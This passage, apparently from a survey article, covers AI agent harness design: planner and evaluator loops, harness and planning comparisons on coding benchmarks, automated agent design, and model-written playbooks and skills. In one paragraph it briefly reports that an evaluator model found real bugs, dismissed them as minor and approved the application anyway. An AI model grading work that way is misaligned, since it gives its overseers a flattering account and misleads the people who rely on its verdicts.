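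| Sprints | Kept the work coherent | Removed; the generator worked coherently for over two hours |
| Planner | Replaced a specification that users had to write | Kept; without it, the generator built an application with fewer features |
| Evaluator | Found significant problems throughout the build | Moved to the end; useful only on tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone |

The new version built a music production program for the browser in about 4 hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button still didn't capture any sound after the generator had fixed some of the faults. The generator's own specification had called for much of what was missing.

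The finding about the evaluator is plausible, because a critic has little to repair when the model usually gets a task right. But the account describes only a few runs, which one developer judged by eye, and a company published it about its own product. It gives no scores for the versions with and without each part. Rajasekaran also removed the sprints after changing the model, so Opus 4.5 might have managed without them too. The planner's benefit is equally uncertain, because its prompt asked for ambition and the generator working alone had no such instruction. Giving the generator the same instruction would show whether a separate planner is necessary.

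### What the developer still did

The planner took over the human job of writing the specification, but the evaluator created a new one, deciding how it should grade. For an earlier experiment on web page design, Rajasekaran wrote criteria for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Design quality and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. Examples with detailed scores brought the evaluator's judgement closer to the developer's.

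The criteria improved the pages even before the evaluator gave any feedback, because the generator had them in its prompt too. So part of the loop's benefit came from a better first prompt, the same effect that Huang and colleagues found in Self-Refine. As a side effect, the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the designs towards one particular look.

Checking software took more work. In early runs, the evaluator found real bugs but then decided they were minor and approved the application. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for decisions that a person would have made differently and rewrote its prompt. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed some bugs in less obvious features. In the music program, it could check whether a button worked but couldn't hear the result.

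### Assumptions that go stale

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes from such experience that builders add components to do what a model can't, and that these components stay after a newer model can do the work itself. Its main example is the context resets, which became "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

A component can also become useful only once a model is good enough. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Anthropic let models summarise their own history when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. The notes that models kept while playing Pokémon improved too. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files held almost the same notes on caterpillar-like Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten organised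 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

Some structure exists for reasons unrelated to a model's weaknesses. *Agent Harness Design* recommends that a user confirm actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping passwords and access tokens outside the environment where the model's code runs. The alternative, giving the agent a token with narrow permissions, assumes that the model can't do much damage with it. That assumption also becomes outdated as models improve, but in this case the improvement calls for a stronger barrier.

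### Simple and elaborate harnesses in independent tests

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and much longer instructions (about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code). Liu and Han also repeated many runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. The table shows success rates on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, excluding the 45 hardest. Two figures in a cell are from two identical runs.

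| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest bugs, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. Opus 5.5 fixed 37 of the 45 with mini-SWE-agent, 38 with OpenCode and 36 or 37 with Claude Code.

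One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue a response that hits the length limit. Costs also differed for some models. GLM-5.3-Flash cost about three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no clear gain in success.

This is good evidence that an elaborate harness adds little when a strong model fixes bugs. It is weaker evidence about applications that take hours to build, because a bug report already defines the job. For comparison, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that changing the model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 raised mini-SWE-agent's score on the same benchmark from 52.8% to 76.8%.

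Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested planning separately by building one harness and switching its planning component on and off. With planning on, the model wrote a plan before acting, could update it with a tool, and saw it again at every step.

| Model | Bugs fixed without planning | With planning | Cost per task without → with |
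|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |

Only the smallest model's gain was statistically reliable. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with a plan. For the two strongest models, planning mainly saved money by cutting out checks they would otherwise have made after the edit. These results are compatible with Rajasekaran's experience with the planner, because the planner in that harness decided how much to build, whereas the person who files a bug report has already made that decision.

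Fan and colleagues also show that a component's value can depend on the size of the context window as well as on the model. With a window of 32,000 tokens, Nemotron-3 550B fixed 6.4% of the bugs when the harness did nothing about overflow, and 55.6% when it shortened and summarised the history. With 128,000 tokens, the figures were 59.8% and 65.8%. A builder with a large window might remove this component, but someone running the same model on cheaper hardware with a smaller window would need it.

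Results from other kinds of task support minimal harnesses less clearly. *Mingbird* (2026) cites *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of three harnesses in which the choice of harness changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. The comparison set out to test whether these gaps shrink for the strongest models. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do. On research tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every harness, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 varied far more and did best in a minimal one. A harness can therefore matter more for a strong model if it hinders the model.

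A minimal harness can also lack something that long tasks need. *AutoLab* (2026) ran four models on problems where an agent can keep improving a program for hours. In mini-SWE-agent, a harness designed for fixing bugs, the models tended to submit too early. The researchers had to notice this and add a small piece of structure, a prompt that told the models to keep going.

### Searching for better agents

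If people have to keep revising harnesses, a model might do the revising. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had one model, the "meta agent", write other agents as Python code:

```
archive = seven designs by people, with their scores
repeat 30 times:
    design = meta_agent(archive)       # an idea, then code, then two rounds of self-criticism
    score  = accuracy of design on validation questions
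    add design and score to archive
return the best design
```

GPT-4 wrote the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. For each benchmark, the table compares the best human design with the best one from the search.

| Benchmark | Best human design | Best design from the search |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.9% | 69.6% |
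| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The search used accuracy on questions with known answers as its signal, so it depended on those answers even though the finished agents didn't see them. People also supplied the starting designs, which included chain of thought and Self-Refine, and a small framework with functions for querying a model. Every task was a single question, so the study doesn't test whether a model can design a harness for work that takes hours.

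The best design for one model could also be worse than another design on a later model. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, the best agent for GPT-3.5 had an elaborate feedback system and solved 13.7% of the puzzles. Another agent, with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, solved 12.7%. On Claude Sonnet, the agent with simpler feedback solved 48.3% and the elaborate one solved 38.7%.

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested whether the search learned from its discoveries by repeating it on the same four benchmarks and varying which designs the meta agent could see. The starting designs averaged 49.0 on the test questions. The search reached 52.2 when the meta agent saw every earlier design, 55.9 when it saw only the starting designs, and 55.2 when it saw the seven best so far. Showing it the full archive, which Hu and colleagues considered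 central, worked worse than showing it none of its discoveries. Much of the benefit may have come from making many independent attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one, as with a voting or best-of-several baseline for reflection.

The search also rarely recovered its cost. El and colleagues divided the total cost, including the design work, by the number of correct answers. On DROP and MMLU, an agent found by the search became cheaper than a human-designed one only after about 15,000 questions, and on the other two benchmarks it never became cheaper.

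### Playbooks written from experience

A less drastic option than rewriting the agent's code is to leave it unchanged and have models write the advice in the prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this advice a "playbook", a list of short entries such as a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake. A generator attempts a task, a reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns the lessons into new entries. Like ExpeL's rules, each entry has a count of how often it helped or harmed.

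An ordinary program merges the entries into the playbook because a model can lose most of its memory when rewriting it. In an earlier method, a model rewrote its whole memory after each task, and one rewrite shrank it from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory. People set the rule that models may add to the playbook but not rewrite it.

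All three roles ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with long reasoning switched off. The table shows results after practice on training tasks, with and without the correct answers available to the reflector.

| Benchmark | No playbook | Playbook, with gold labels | Playbook, without gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps such as email) | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| FiNER (labelling terms in financial reports) | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
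| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |

In AppWorld the agent writes code, and running it shows whether it worked, so the labels added little. In FiNER the agent chooses among 139 categories with nothing to tell it when it has chosen wrongly, and almost the whole gain disappeared without labels. When the agent instead updated its playbook during the test, still without labels, its FiNER score fell to 67.3%, worse than with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading lessons can pollute the playbook. Formula is an exception, since the playbook helped a great deal there without labels, and the experiment doesn't show why.

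*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that a later method reached a higher training accuracy with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. Even with faster learning, a signal is still needed to separate good lessons from bad ones.

### Writing a harness and making use of it

A self-improving agent can fail because the advice written for it is poor or because the model doesn't use that advice. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by pairing different models. One model, the solver, worked on tasks in batches. After each batch, a second model, the "evolver", read the record and edited the files that the solver could consult. Most of these files were "skills", written procedures for a kind of task. The solver attempted each task before the evolver saw it, so a skill couldn't contain the answer to the task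 that tested it.

The choice of evolver made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, skills from seven evolvers raised the average score of three solvers by 5.9 to 8.2 points. Skills from Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 7.4 points, and those from Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, by 6.8. In one data-processing task, both models wrote a skill with the same five steps, including a filter that the solver had missed on its own.

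The gains behind that average varied widely by solver. With Opus 4.6 as the evolver, Qwen3-235B gained 17.3 points, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.8 and Opus 4.6 itself gained 2.2. The small evolver's skills didn't help Sonnet on this benchmark. The next table shows each solver with the best of three evolvers.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified, no skills | With the best evolver | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
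| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 40.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 42.0% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 76.0% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 76.8% | 2.6 |

The gains for the three Claude models may be noise. Liu and Han cite ten identical runs on this benchmark whose scores differed by up to 6 points, and choosing the best of three evolvers favors lucky results. The middle models' gains are too large to explain this way.

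Weak models had trouble using the skills. On SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks from different fields, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in 25% of its attempts, and a judging model found that it followed the skill in only 14% of those. Opus 4.6 opened one in 96% and followed it in 76%. In one case, Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request in the same message as its analysis, and the harness rejected the message because it accepted only one kind of content per message. A harness that accepted both would have opened the file, so the people who designed the format are responsible for some of this failure.

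People also supplied feedback through the benchmark, whose scores and grader's comments the evolver received after every batch. An agent in ordinary use wouldn't have these. On SWE-bench, the solver started with a human-written workflow that told it to understand the issue, find the code, plan, edit and verify. SkillsBench comes with skills that people prepared, but Lin and colleagues started with none and didn't compare the models' skills with the prepared ones. Their study shows that models can write useful procedures, but not whether those are as good as a person's.

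An automatically written harness may also be no better than a simple one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a system that started with only a command line and evolved its own harness, reaching 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, has a reported score of about 74%, though the two scores may come from different models.

### An algorithm for 3-SAT and everyday code

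Two reports from October 2026 seem to conflict on how much human help AI needs. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm solves 3-SAT, a logic problem that many researchers had believed to require exponential time, in subexponential time. The same month, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

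The work differed in how people could check it. A claim about an algorithm's running time covers every possible input, so no number of trial runs can establish it, but a proof can. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step. OpenAI's separate proof of the same result included a formal version, as Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Decades earlier, researchers had also stated the problem exactly. A model working on it can discard failed attempts without asking a person which ones failed.

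Code at a company usually has tests too, but they cover only what someone thought to test. No program can decide whether a change is worth making or fits what users want. That probably accounts for some of the 88%. Company rules and habit may account for more, since a person may steer a change that the model could have finished alone. The figures also aren't comparable as measures of ability, because the 3-SAT result is one success, with no count of failed attempts on other problems, while the 88% covers changes of every kind.

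Even with a good checker, people can still be needed during the work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result about the Riemann zeta function, together with Claude's formal version of the proof. Claude at first expressed doubt about its finding and reached the result only "after some encouraging prompts". The prompts encouraged persistence and supplied no mathematics, much like the one *AutoLab* added to mini-SWE-agent.

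In software, people can also shift their effort from writing code to setting up the conditions in which an agent writes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a product with about a million lines of code that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built without writing any of them by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure to work towards broad goals.
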